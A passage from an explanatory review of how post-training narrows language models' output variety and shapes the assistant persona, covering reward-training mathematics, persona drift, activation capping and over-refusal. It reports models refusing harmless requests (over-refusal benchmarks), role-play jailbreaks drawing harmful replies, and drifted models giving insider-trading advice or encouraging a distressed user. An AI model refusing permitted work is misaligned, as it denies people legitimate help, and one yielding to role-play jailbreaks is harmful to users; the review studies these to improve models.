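RL-Zero seems to preserve variety better than Think or Instruct, but it also learned less. On a set of school mathematics problems, its versions answered 50 to 61 percent correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for Think and 80 percent for Instruct. In creative writing, it kept nearly all the base model's variety, but its stories were no better, winning about half of their comparisons with the base model's.

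In other training pipelines, the stage that narrows outputs most varies. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of OLMo 2, the previous generation, on story writing. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered it by 42 percent and DPO by 21 percent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered it by 15 percent and DPO by 26 percent. In another open pipeline, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Starting from the SFT model, DPO and an RLHF algorithm called PPO each lowered it further, to about 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on the model's latest answers lowered it less.

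*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) used a different measure on the smaller OLMo 2 model. They showed a base model a series of answers and calculated how surprising the last one was after it had processed the others, with a correction so that gibberish would not count as variety. The score fell at every stage, from base model to SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning. The overall decline is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one measure, though the small rise in Think's final stage shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always add to the decline.

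### What disappears

In the Olmo 3 models, variety of meaning fell much more than variety of wording. On story prompts, a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while the distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A user who compares two answers word by word could miss the narrowing. Across all tasks, the 16 answers to a prompt amounted to about 3.4 distinct kinds of answer in the base model and 1.8 in the finished models.

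An AI judge preferred stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. But the judge compared stories in pairs, so a formula that made each story good would win every comparison, however often the model reused it.

The earlier breakdown showed that some of the lost variety was error, in a proportion that depends on the task. In school mathematics, post-training both removed errors and narrowed the range of correct answers. About 8.5 of the base model's 16 answers were correct, and they amounted to 1.7 kinds of answer. The finished models gave about 15 correct answers out of 16, but these amounted to only 1.3 to 1.6 kinds. When Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of the 16 answers as the model's final one, accuracy improved by 24 percent for the base model but by only 0.4 percent for Think, because 16 nearly identical answers provide little more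 information than one.

Developers want some of this narrowing even when no answer is wrong. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 80 percent likely to be true. A pure text predictor might answer "yes" in 80 percent of conversations and "no" in the rest, whereas an assistant should say "probably" every time. This narrowing doesn't lose knowledge, because each answer now expresses the uncertainty that previously appeared as variation between answers. That argument doesn't justify narrowing the range of jokes, stories or random numbers a model produces.

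### Why reward training concentrates probability

The mathematics of preference training explains why a small advantage in reward can remove most of a model's variety. For a given prompt, the RLHF objective given earlier can be written in full as

*J*(*π*) = Σ *π*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *β* Σ *π*(*y*) log[*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)]

where *r*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y*, *π*(*y*) is the probability that the new model gives it and *π*₀(*y*) is its probability under the reference model, which is usually the SFT model. The part that *β* multiplies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Because *r* equals *β* log exp(*r*/*β*), the two sums combine into one:

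*J*(*π*) = −*β* Σ *π*(*y*) log[*π*(*y*) / (*π*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*))]

The values of *π*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, *Z*, gives a proper distribution:

*π*\*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

With this definition, the objective becomes *β* log *Z* − *β* KL(*π*, *π*\*). *Z* does not depend on the new model, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when *π* = *π*\*. The ideal result of training is therefore the reference model's probability multiplied by an exponential function of the reward. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) uses the same proof for generative models in general.

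Suppose only two answers are possible. The reference model gives answer X a probability of 0.2 and answer Y a probability of 0.8, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.8. The odds of X against Y after ideal training are

(0.2/0.8) × exp((1.0 − 0.8)/*β*)

If the rewards and the reference model stay the same, lowering *β* from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the probability of X from 27 percent to 93 percent, because the exponential grows from about 1.5 to about 55.

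The example also shows that reward training doesn't have to reduce variety. At *β* = 0.5 the split between X and Y is 27 to 73, which is more even than the original 20 to 80. The split becomes even when *β* is about 0.14, and below that X becomes the more common answer. Variety rises and then falls as *β* shrinks because the reward favours the answer that was originally rarer. If it had favoured the common one, variety would have fallen from the start.

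*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues from this formula that the objective's optimum often lacks variety, so even an algorithm that optimizes it perfectly will collapse. At a *β* of 0.001, which the paper gives as a low value, the chance of Y in the example is less than 1 in 10⁸⁶.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but seems to conclude the opposite, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that every answer with nonzero probability under the reference model still has nonzero probability after training. The proof is correct, but a probability of 1 in 10⁸⁶ would satisfy it. The two papers disagree mainly about what counts as collapse. A user would effectively never see Y, but Y remains as hidden variation because the model could still produce it.

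### When several answers are equally good

In tasks with checkable results, every correct answer often gets the same reward. The exponential terms then cancel, so the odds between two correct answers stay the same as in the reference model for any value of *β*. If X and Y were both correct in the example, X would stay at 20 percent.

Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 40 percent to a common correct solution, 10 percent to a rare correct one and 50 percent to a wrong answer. Ideal training with a low *β* removes the wrong answer and leaves the correct solutions at 80 and 20 percent. Both probabilities double, but the common solution gains 40 percentage points and the rare one gains 10. *SAGE* (2026) describes this as a systematic neglect of rare but valid lines of reasoning, since training boosts each one only in proportion to its starting probability.

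One long answer can be far more probable than another before training begins. If each of its tokens is 10 percent more probable than the other's, the whole answer is more than 13,000 times as probable after 100 tokens. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore expect equal rewards to produce a single dominant answer in practice. In the ideal case, though, training with equal rewards only preserves this imbalance, because it removes errors without changing the relative probabilities of the correct answers.

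So this formula alone can't explain the narrowing among correct answers in Olmo 3. The formula is relevant to the DPO stage, since DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF, but the Olmo 3 developers used no KL penalty in reinforcement learning. That amounts to setting *β* to zero, which should produce the most severe collapse, yet RL-Zero kept 93 percent of the variety. Training probably stopped long before reaching the optimum, as RL-Zero's modest accuracy suggests.

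When training falls short of the optimum, the result also depends on the path training takes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes a model towards collapse even among outcomes of similar quality, and that the KL penalty only opposes this push. Collapse can happen, for example, because training reinforces only the answers the model produces. If one correct solution appears four times as often as another, it is reinforced about four times as often, which makes it more common still. The last stage of Instruct's training fits this account. On school mathematics, reinforcement learning alone removed 37 percent of the base model's variety.

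*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another explanation, based on the direction of the KL divergence, which is not symmetric. Reverse KL, the usual choice, heavily penalizes a model for writing answers that are very unlikely under the target distribution. Forward KL penalizes it for failing to write answers that the target includes. If a model can't match the target exactly, reverse KL lets it concentrate on a few answers that are very likely to be valid, and the paper attributes the collapse it analyses to this.

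GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the common inference that forward KL keeps answers varied. When a developer replaces the reverse KL penalty with a forward KL penalty in ordinary reward training, the distribution that training aims for also changes, and it can still be concentrated on one answer. Their objection is weaker against methods that first define a varied target distribution and then use forward KL to match it, because the target already contains the variety.

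### Human raters prefer familiar text

The derivation takes the rewards as given, but the rewards may favour conventional answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If the people who compare answers share this tendency, a reward model trained on their choices will learn it, even if the rest of training works perfectly.

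To test this, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which answers have separate ratings for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness, and calculated how probable each answer was under a base model. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They model the reward as

*r*(*y*) = true quality + *α* log *π*₀(*y*)

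and estimated *α* at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, in both cases with a margin of 0.07.

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum raises the reference probability to a power:

*π*\*(*y*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*)^(1 + *α*/*β*) × exp(true quality/*β*)

Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If *α* equals *β*, the power is 2, and an 80 to 20 split between two equally good answers becomes 94 to 6. Unlike the case of equal rewards, this is real narrowing, because the odds shift towards the more common answer. When *β* is small, even a weak preference among raters for the familiar is enough to cause it.

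The evidence for typicality bias is reasonably good, but the size of the bias is uncertain. Helpfulness covers more than correctness, so raters may have preferred some of the probable answers because they were clearer, which is a real merit. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so one can't predict how much a model will narrow just by inserting 0.57 into the formula. Typicality bias also can't explain losses of diversity at the SFT stage when the examples come from other models and nobody compares answers.

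Reward models also cannot reward a set of answers for being varied, because they normally score one answer at a time. If one joke scores slightly higher than all the others, a model earns the most reward by telling it to every user, even though readers would object once they had heard it twice.

### Whether the favourite answer changes too

The formula allows post-training either to make a base model's most likely answer more dominant or to replace it with a different one. Only the first would be canalization in the strict sense. Typicality bias and equal rewards keep the reference model's most likely answer in place, while differences in reward can displace it, as happens to Y in the example when *β* falls. One Llama model's most common random number did change, as noted earlier, but random numbers are an odd case.

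Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses, then measured the probability that base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families gave to each response. The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every direct comparison, but the average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models.

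People are inconsistent, so a model that had only become more certain would fit them worse by this measure. But its top choice in each case would not change, so it would match the human response just as often. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models matched less often, which means that some of the top choices must have changed and greater certainty cannot be the whole explanation.

Within the Qwen family, the gap between base and instruction-following models grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models got closer to human behaviour. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn human errors and habits from text, and that post-training then overwrites them with correct answers.

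Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that post-trained models were usually worse than their base models at predicting people's decisions in games lasting several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money. They compared 120 pairs of models on 10,050 decisions. The base model predicted better in 213 valid comparisons and the post-trained model in 22. When both models received the same plain prompt, the base models still predicted better five times as often as the post-trained models, so the chat format was not responsible.

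The result reversed in simpler situations. Post-trained models won about four times as often on single-round games and about twice as often on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history. In the single-round games, their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. People come fairly close to this equilibrium in such games, but over many rounds they retaliate and return favours.

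A shift towards how people ought to play explains why post-training helps with one kind of game and hurts with another, which uniform sharpening would not obviously do. It also fits the experiment with assistant-style openings, if post-training raises the probability of a sensible, cooperative way of answering that the base model already used, but less often. Post-training therefore seems to move the typical answer and reduce the spread around it, and only the reduced spread resembles canalization in the strict sense.

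Further training can also bring a model's behaviour closer to people's when the data and objective favour that. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on some of the psychology experiments. On tasks it had not encountered in training, it fitted human behaviour better than its starting model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

### How to keep more variety

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers along with the probability of each. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request, and they estimate that it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. A model can evidently still write different jokes even if it tells the same one about coffee in five separate chats.

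The stated probabilities may contribute little. On a four-point scale, human raters scored the variety of the jokes at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a simple list of five and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93 percent of the possible answers to simple questions and the version with probabilities covered 87 percent.

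These results qualify the claim by Karouzos and colleagues that nothing done after training can fix the loss of variety. They tried removing the reasoning, which did not help, but asking for a list is a different intervention. Much of the variety missing from answers to the usual kind of question appears to remain in the model, since changing the question brings a good part of it back.

Developers can also choose more varied examples, as the recovery in the Instruct line suggests. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several such methods, including DivPO, which favours rare, high-quality answers when selecting pairs for preference training, and CRPO, which adds rewards for novelty and surprise. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* describes a method that starts earlier, attaching short descriptive labels to documents during the base model's training.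 Post-training then improves the answers while leaving the distribution of labels alone. In use, the model picks a label at random, then writes an answer to fit it. In the best case, this method caused a sixth as much collapse as ordinary SFT. The paper also found that the collapse from ordinary SFT is worse in larger models, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

Other methods change the reward. The formula for the optimum shows how large a bonus a rare answer needs to become as likely as a common one:

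*r*(X) − *r*(Y) = *β* log[*π*₀(Y)/*π*₀(X)]

If answers X and Y have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 before training and *β* is 0.05, a reward difference of only 0.07 would make them equally likely. For example, if both are correct and Y earns a reward of 1, X would need a reward of 1.07. GX-Chen and colleagues used this rule to build a training method that raises the rewards of good but improbable answers without changing those of bad ones. In their tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, the method increased variety without lowering quality.

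*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that more common outcomes receive less reward. In the ideal case, each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its original reward. Rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 would give a 56 to 44 split, compared with 93 to 7 in the earlier example.

Several papers replace reverse KL instead. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have overlooked this option, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* reports that such alternatives improved success on both single and repeated attempts. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes a group of answers to one prompt, uses each answer's reward to calculate how probable it should be, and trains the model towards those probabilities with forward KL. This method avoids the objection about merely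 swapping penalties because it specifies a varied target.

For some requests, the right distribution of answers is known in advance. *MaD-RL* (2026) samples many answers, counts how often each one appears and rewards the model for matching the desired frequencies. A developer could use this method to train a model to roll a die, even though no single roll is better than another. Most requests have no such target. For a story or a contested political question, a developer would have to decide which answers to include and how often each should appear. Developers also make that decision in ordinary post-training, through their choice of examples, raters and *β*.

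## Whether models return to the assistant character when disturbed

Post-training narrows a model's range of answers and also gives it a default character. If that character sits in a valley of the inference landscape, a model pushed away from it by something in the conversation should return without being told to. Few experiments test exactly this. Most measure whether conversations that begin differently end alike, or whether a later message can bring the model back.

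### An altered sentence about Grace Hopper

In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) tried an early version of the test on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The base and chat versions each completed the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The chat version's descriptions of the computer scientist fell into four clusters by meaning, while the base model's were scattered. Mohammadi then took one of the chat version's usual openings, changed the start of the next sentence to "She was not", and let the model continue. It first produced words it would normally give a low probability, then returned to one of its usual descriptions.

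This is a single worked example from one pair of small models, and Mohammadi gives no success rate. Mohammadi saw no similar clusters in the base model, even at low temperatures, but shows only the chat model continuing the altered opening. The disturbance was also mild, since "She was not" can easily continue "only a mathematician but also a naval officer". The model's confidence recovered along with the content, but recovering confidence is not specific to post-trained models. When Yang and colleagues inserted random tokens, both base and post-trained models soon narrowed their options again.

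### Models that debate themselves and each other

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The opposing sides were either two copies of one model (self-play) or two different models (mixed play). Like Karouzos and colleagues, they represented the meaning of each message numerically. They then subtracted the average for the topic, so the remaining differences mostly reflect how a model argues.

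The self-play debates started close together, but each model's debates moved toward a separate region, whatever the topic. This also happened when both copies of a model had a neutral role. Ko and Geiping ran a selection of the debates three times, and each debate ended in a similar place every time.

Their numerical score for how separate these regions are is less convincing. It takes the average squared distance between a model's endings and those of its nearest neighbour, and divides it by the spread of the model's own endings. They read any value above 1 as separation. But that average distance already contains both spreads, so the score works out as

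1 + (neighbour's spread / own spread) + (squared distance between the centres / own spread)

The score cannot fall below 1, and two models with identical sets of endings would score 2. The eight reported scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, and four are below 2. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence than these scores.

Mixed play comes closer to a recovery test, because the partner disturbs the model. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model's ending moved from its own self-play ending (0) towards its partner's (1). Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27 on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. Across 17 pairs, the two models ended 23.6 percent closer together than in self-play. Chance probably inflates these figures. If a self-play debate ends unusually far from the partner's region by chance, the next debate will tend to end nearer to it even if the partner has no influence.

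Some of the influence seems real, because models picked up habits from each other. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners did so more than they had in self-play. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral whichever side they were assigned to defend, while Grok kept a strong position throughout.

### Conversations with no task

Conversations without a set topic can end much more strangely. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, they usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and then to spiritual language and strings of symbols. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

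Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for this state in seven other models, using 60-message conversations that opened with "Hello!". DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it within the first half of the conversation and stayed there, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. So the state is not unique to one company's training, and models from the same company can differ, as the two Claude models did.

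Conversations between copies of other models end differently. In experiments from early 2026, two copies of a model talked for 30 turns after an open invitation to discuss anything. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and procedures, then keep refining them. When instructions banned frameworks, code and numbered versions, the conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the two copies had built a branching decision procedure. When they were given rock climbing as a topic without the bans, they ended up repeating the same remark about climbing grades to each other. With both the bans and the topic, all three conversations stayed on climbing, though in very technical detail. The open invitations were all similar in tone, so the results are weaker evidence of how conversations with other openings would end.

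The same experiments ran five conversations with each version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models from successive stages of training. After SFT, the Instruct model soon got stuck repeating two messages of polite assistant phrases word for word. After DPO, it wrote programming tutorials and fantasy stories. Among the Think versions, an early SFT version repeated lists of safety policies with ever-longer chains of postscripts, and a later one sent identical paragraphs back and forth. Early in reinforcement learning, the conversations covered physics and biology. Later, four out of five became meditative, as did two out of five with the released model.

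There are two main explanations for such endings. Post-training may create them, or a long, odd conversation may gradually weaken the effects of post-training, so that the model reverts to base-model behaviour such as getting stuck in repetition.

The content of the endings in the Olmo results changed from one training stage to the next, which favours the first explanation for that content. One would also expect repeated offers of help from an over-trained assistant rather than from a model of ordinary web text. The second explanation has some support too, because post-trained models sometimes lapse into base-model text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked to repeat one word many times and whose output eventually turned into something like its original training data.

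Both explanations could be partly right. Repeated text makes further repetition more likely in any language model, while post-training may determine what gets repeated. Scott Alexander's explanation of the spiritual endings fits this. He suggests that each copy reflects the other's mood back slightly more strongly, so a small bias towards warmth grows over many turns. Researchers could separate the explanations by running the same conversations with base models, which the Olmo comparison left out.

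These endings are not returns to the assistant character. The model is talking to a copy of itself instead of a user, and no new question or task arrives from outside. Many starting points lead to similar endings, as the word "attractor" implies, but the endings are often far from how an assistant normally behaves.

### Measuring distance from the Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured models' character from their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. The study used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

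They had each model play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five different instructions for each character. That gave 1,200 answers per character. Another model checked whether the answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations for those that were. They did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

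*v* = (average activations as the Assistant) − (average activations across the other characters)

A reply's position on the axis is how far its activations extend in the direction *v*. Roles such as evaluator and consultant lie near the Assistant end, while roles such as ghost, hermit and bard lie near the other end. Lu and colleagues separately calculated the direction along which the characters differ most from one another, and it closely matches the axis.

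Pushing activations along the axis, away from the Assistant, made models more willing to take on other identities, and Qwen invented a birthplace and a career. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose whatever the question. This prose resembles the spiritual endings of conversations that models have with themselves. Those conversations might therefore also leave the Assistant's region, but a similar style is only weak evidence of that.

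The axis comes partly from the base model. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and steered the corresponding base models along it. When steered towards the Assistant end, the base models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of therapists or consultants, and less often with a religious purpose. Post-training apparently built the Assistant partly out of helpful human characters that the base model could already imitate.

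### Which conversations cause drift

Persona drift is movement away from a model's usual character during a conversation. Lu and colleagues studied it by having other language models play users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness.

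The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. It explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the reply moved from the one before. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where it was before. So a ball rolling across a fixed landscape is not a very good picture of drift. Juliani and colleagues' version, in which the surroundings help determine the landscape's shape, fits better, because each message can create a different valley. (The messages also depend on the earlier conversation, so the two influences are hard to separate completely.)

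One conversation does show a return to the assistant character. The user began by telling Qwen to play an information broker who arranges insider trading, and the model gave unethical advice in that role. As the user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, the model's activations moved back to the Assistant's range. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but after this shift it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

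Lu and colleagues describe this as evidence of an Assistant attractor. It is a fair test of recovery in one respect, because the instruction to play the broker was still in the conversation. But the user's questions moved the model back, and questions about the broker's past moved it away again. The case shows that ordinary requests can restore the assistant character, but not that the character would have returned without them.

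### Harmful replies and activation capping

Drift matters for safety because the model can lose the Assistant's caution along with its manner. In a larger experiment, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmful replies very rarely followed first replies that were close to the Assistant. The kind of role also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

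In other conversations, nobody was trying to cause harm. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen hedged carefully at first but later told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama encouraged a distressed user who spoke of leaving the world behind.

Activation capping is a way to prevent this. It sets a minimum position on the axis and corrects the activations whenever they fall below it:

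*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activations at one layer, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is their position on the axis and *τ* is the minimum. Suppose *v* has length 1 and the minimum is 5. The formula leaves a position of 6 unchanged, but if the position is 3, it adds 2*v*, which raises the position to 5. In effect, this builds a valley wall on one side. Lu and colleagues applied the formula at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

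They tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without capping, the three models gave harmful replies 65 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when the same kinds of questions came without a role. With the best settings, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent and did not reduce overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In a shorter summary of the research, Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly 50 percent.

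Even the larger figure would leave roughly a quarter to a third of these jailbreaks working. Lu and colleagues also used the same jailbreaks to choose the best of many settings, so the result may be somewhat worse on new ones. When they applied capping and replayed the conversations about consciousness and distress, the models hedged appropriately and suggested contact with other people.

If post-training had already kept models from moving far in that direction, capping would have changed little. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. None of the three models they tested was at the frontier even at the time, and none used extended reasoning, so post-training could hold the models in current products more firmly to the Assistant.

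### Long coding sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and found that coding does not always keep them in the assistant character. They took transcripts of real programming sessions and interrupted them at various points with an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept the assistant's usual impersonal manner. They compared these answers with answers given after meaningless filler of the same length.

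In the main comparison, 23 models read the same session, and the score fell by at least 0.30 in 17 of them. Typically, a model that would have said it had no preferences instead picked Python and gave a reason. The session came from Claude, so models from other companies may partly have been imitating Claude's voice.

Ding and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 57 sessions. The average fall was only 0.165, and the five judge models disagreed about the direction of the change. The model's answers to direct questions about identity still got nearly perfect scores. The change therefore seems to affect the model's manner more than its idea of what it is, and its size is uncertain. A later extension to models current in September 2026 found a large shift in Claude Opus 5 (1.20), almost none in GPT-6 and an intermediate shift in Claude Fable 5.1, so newer models are not uniformly steadier.

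The timing is evidence against a gradual wearing away, because the shift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and then shrank slightly. The model also did not recover when the software compacted the conversation by replacing older messages with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the average change was close to zero.

A short reminder of about 78 tokens restored the assistant's manner in nearly all the models. But the reminder included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which nearly determines the answer to a question about its favourite language. On other tests, which required answers in a strict format, an unrelated exchange of the same form worked as well. As with the information broker, the model returned to the assistant character because of something new in the conversation.

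### When another character fades

Researchers can also assign a model a different character and check whether it returns to the assistant character over time. Developers usually assign a character in the system prompt, which contains instructions placed before the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence that models can drift from such instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and that they gradually stop following a user's rules and revert to their default responses.

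*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a more abrupt case. An agent had been playing a character called Paul. The character was no longer in the system prompt, but its history remained in the conversation. When a user greeted the agent, it spoke of Paul as someone else.

These reversions are perhaps the clearest sign that post-trained models tend towards the assistant character. However, they can occur without any mechanism that actively restores it. One proposed cause is that the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation grows, which leaves little to override its default behaviour.

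### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues offer a general account, the persona selection model, of why the default character can be both familiar and easy to displace. In this account, a base model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing. Their evidence includes the Assistant Axis in base models and the finding that post-trained models largely reuse the internal representations they had before post-training.

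They don't use the canalization analogy, but in its terms post-training would deepen one of many existing valleys and leave the others in place. The other characters would be hidden variation, and a role-playing instruction or an emotional conversation could bring one out. Further training can also change which character the model adopts, but that concerns the learning landscape.

The account works best inside the chat format. Removing that format removed the assistant character altogether when Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats. The model treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file.

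It is an open question whether the Assistant explains everything the system does. On the "operating system" view, the underlying model only simulates, and any goals belong to the characters. On the opposite view, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. A middle position is that post-training adds a simple mechanism for switching between characters, which could serve an aim that none of the characters has. The operating system view predicts that a severe disturbance would produce another character or ordinary text, while the shoggoth view allows that it could bring out goals that never appeared in testing.

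The cat poem is evidence against a strong shoggoth view, because no separate goals appeared when the Assistant was absent. In another experiment, though, the Assistant's preferences apparently influenced text written in the user's voice, which is evidence against pure simulation. A user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many variations, the base model typically chose the two about equally often. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle the question, and they expect that much more post-training could make the account less complete.

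### What the character withstands

The assistant character seems to survive most practical requests, including many harmful ones that don't ask the model to play a role. It also tends to return when another character's instructions lose their influence. Models leave it more easily when told to be someone else, in emotional or philosophical conversations, and in long exchanges with a copy of themselves. Coding sessions can change a model's manner without changing who it says it is. Most of this looks like sensitivity to the current context, and there is little evidence of an active pull back to the assistant character. Researchers could test for such a pull by first moving a model out of the character, then sending only messages that favour neither the Assistant nor its replacement.

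An end state can also be stable without being good, or strange without being dangerous. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the models 300 harmful requests after the models' self-conversations. The share of safe replies rose in every model that had room to improve, and rose most after conversations that ended in spiritual bliss. However, the models that reached bliss were mostly different from those that did not, and in DeepSeek a conversation about arithmetic also made replies safer, so the spiritual content may have had little to do with the improvement.

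False answers may be stable too. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, studied a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on prompts that it sometimes completed truthfully and sometimes falsely. Copying activations from a false answer into a true one made the result false in up to 87.5 percent of trials, while copying from a true answer into a false one corrected it in at most 33.3 percent. Akarlar concludes that false answers are more stable than true ones. The experiment is close to the comparison Kelly proposed between how easily a model gets into a behaviour and how easily it gets out.

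The asymmetry may be smaller than it looks. When the model simply tried these prompts again, it was right only 10.4 percent of the time, so almost any disruption of a true answer might have ended in a false one. The control trials cannot rule this out because they all started from false answers. Each figure also comes from only 24 trials on eight prompts.

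## How trained refusal works and where it fails

People call refusal entrenched more often than any other part of an assistant's behaviour. Ideally, a model would refuse harmful requests however they were worded, and answer harmless ones even if they sounded alarming. Many models fall short on one of these, and some on both.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model's over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts it refuses. Ordinary benchmarks rarely detect over-refusal because their questions, such as mathematics problems, rarely sound dangerous. Researchers therefore write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. The XSTest benchmark has 250 handwritten prompts of this kind, along with similarly worded unsafe prompts for comparison. OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

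Measured refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested several jailbreak defences. Two of them kept refusals below 1 percent on science, mathematics and coding questions, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal in 21 open models, most of them fairly old. The models refused between 0.26 and 40.7 percent of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. Llama 3 8B refused 11 percent of them, including a request for help with a website for debating free speech. On another benchmark, it declined to reply to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that such models react to superficial signs of risk rather than to what the user wants.

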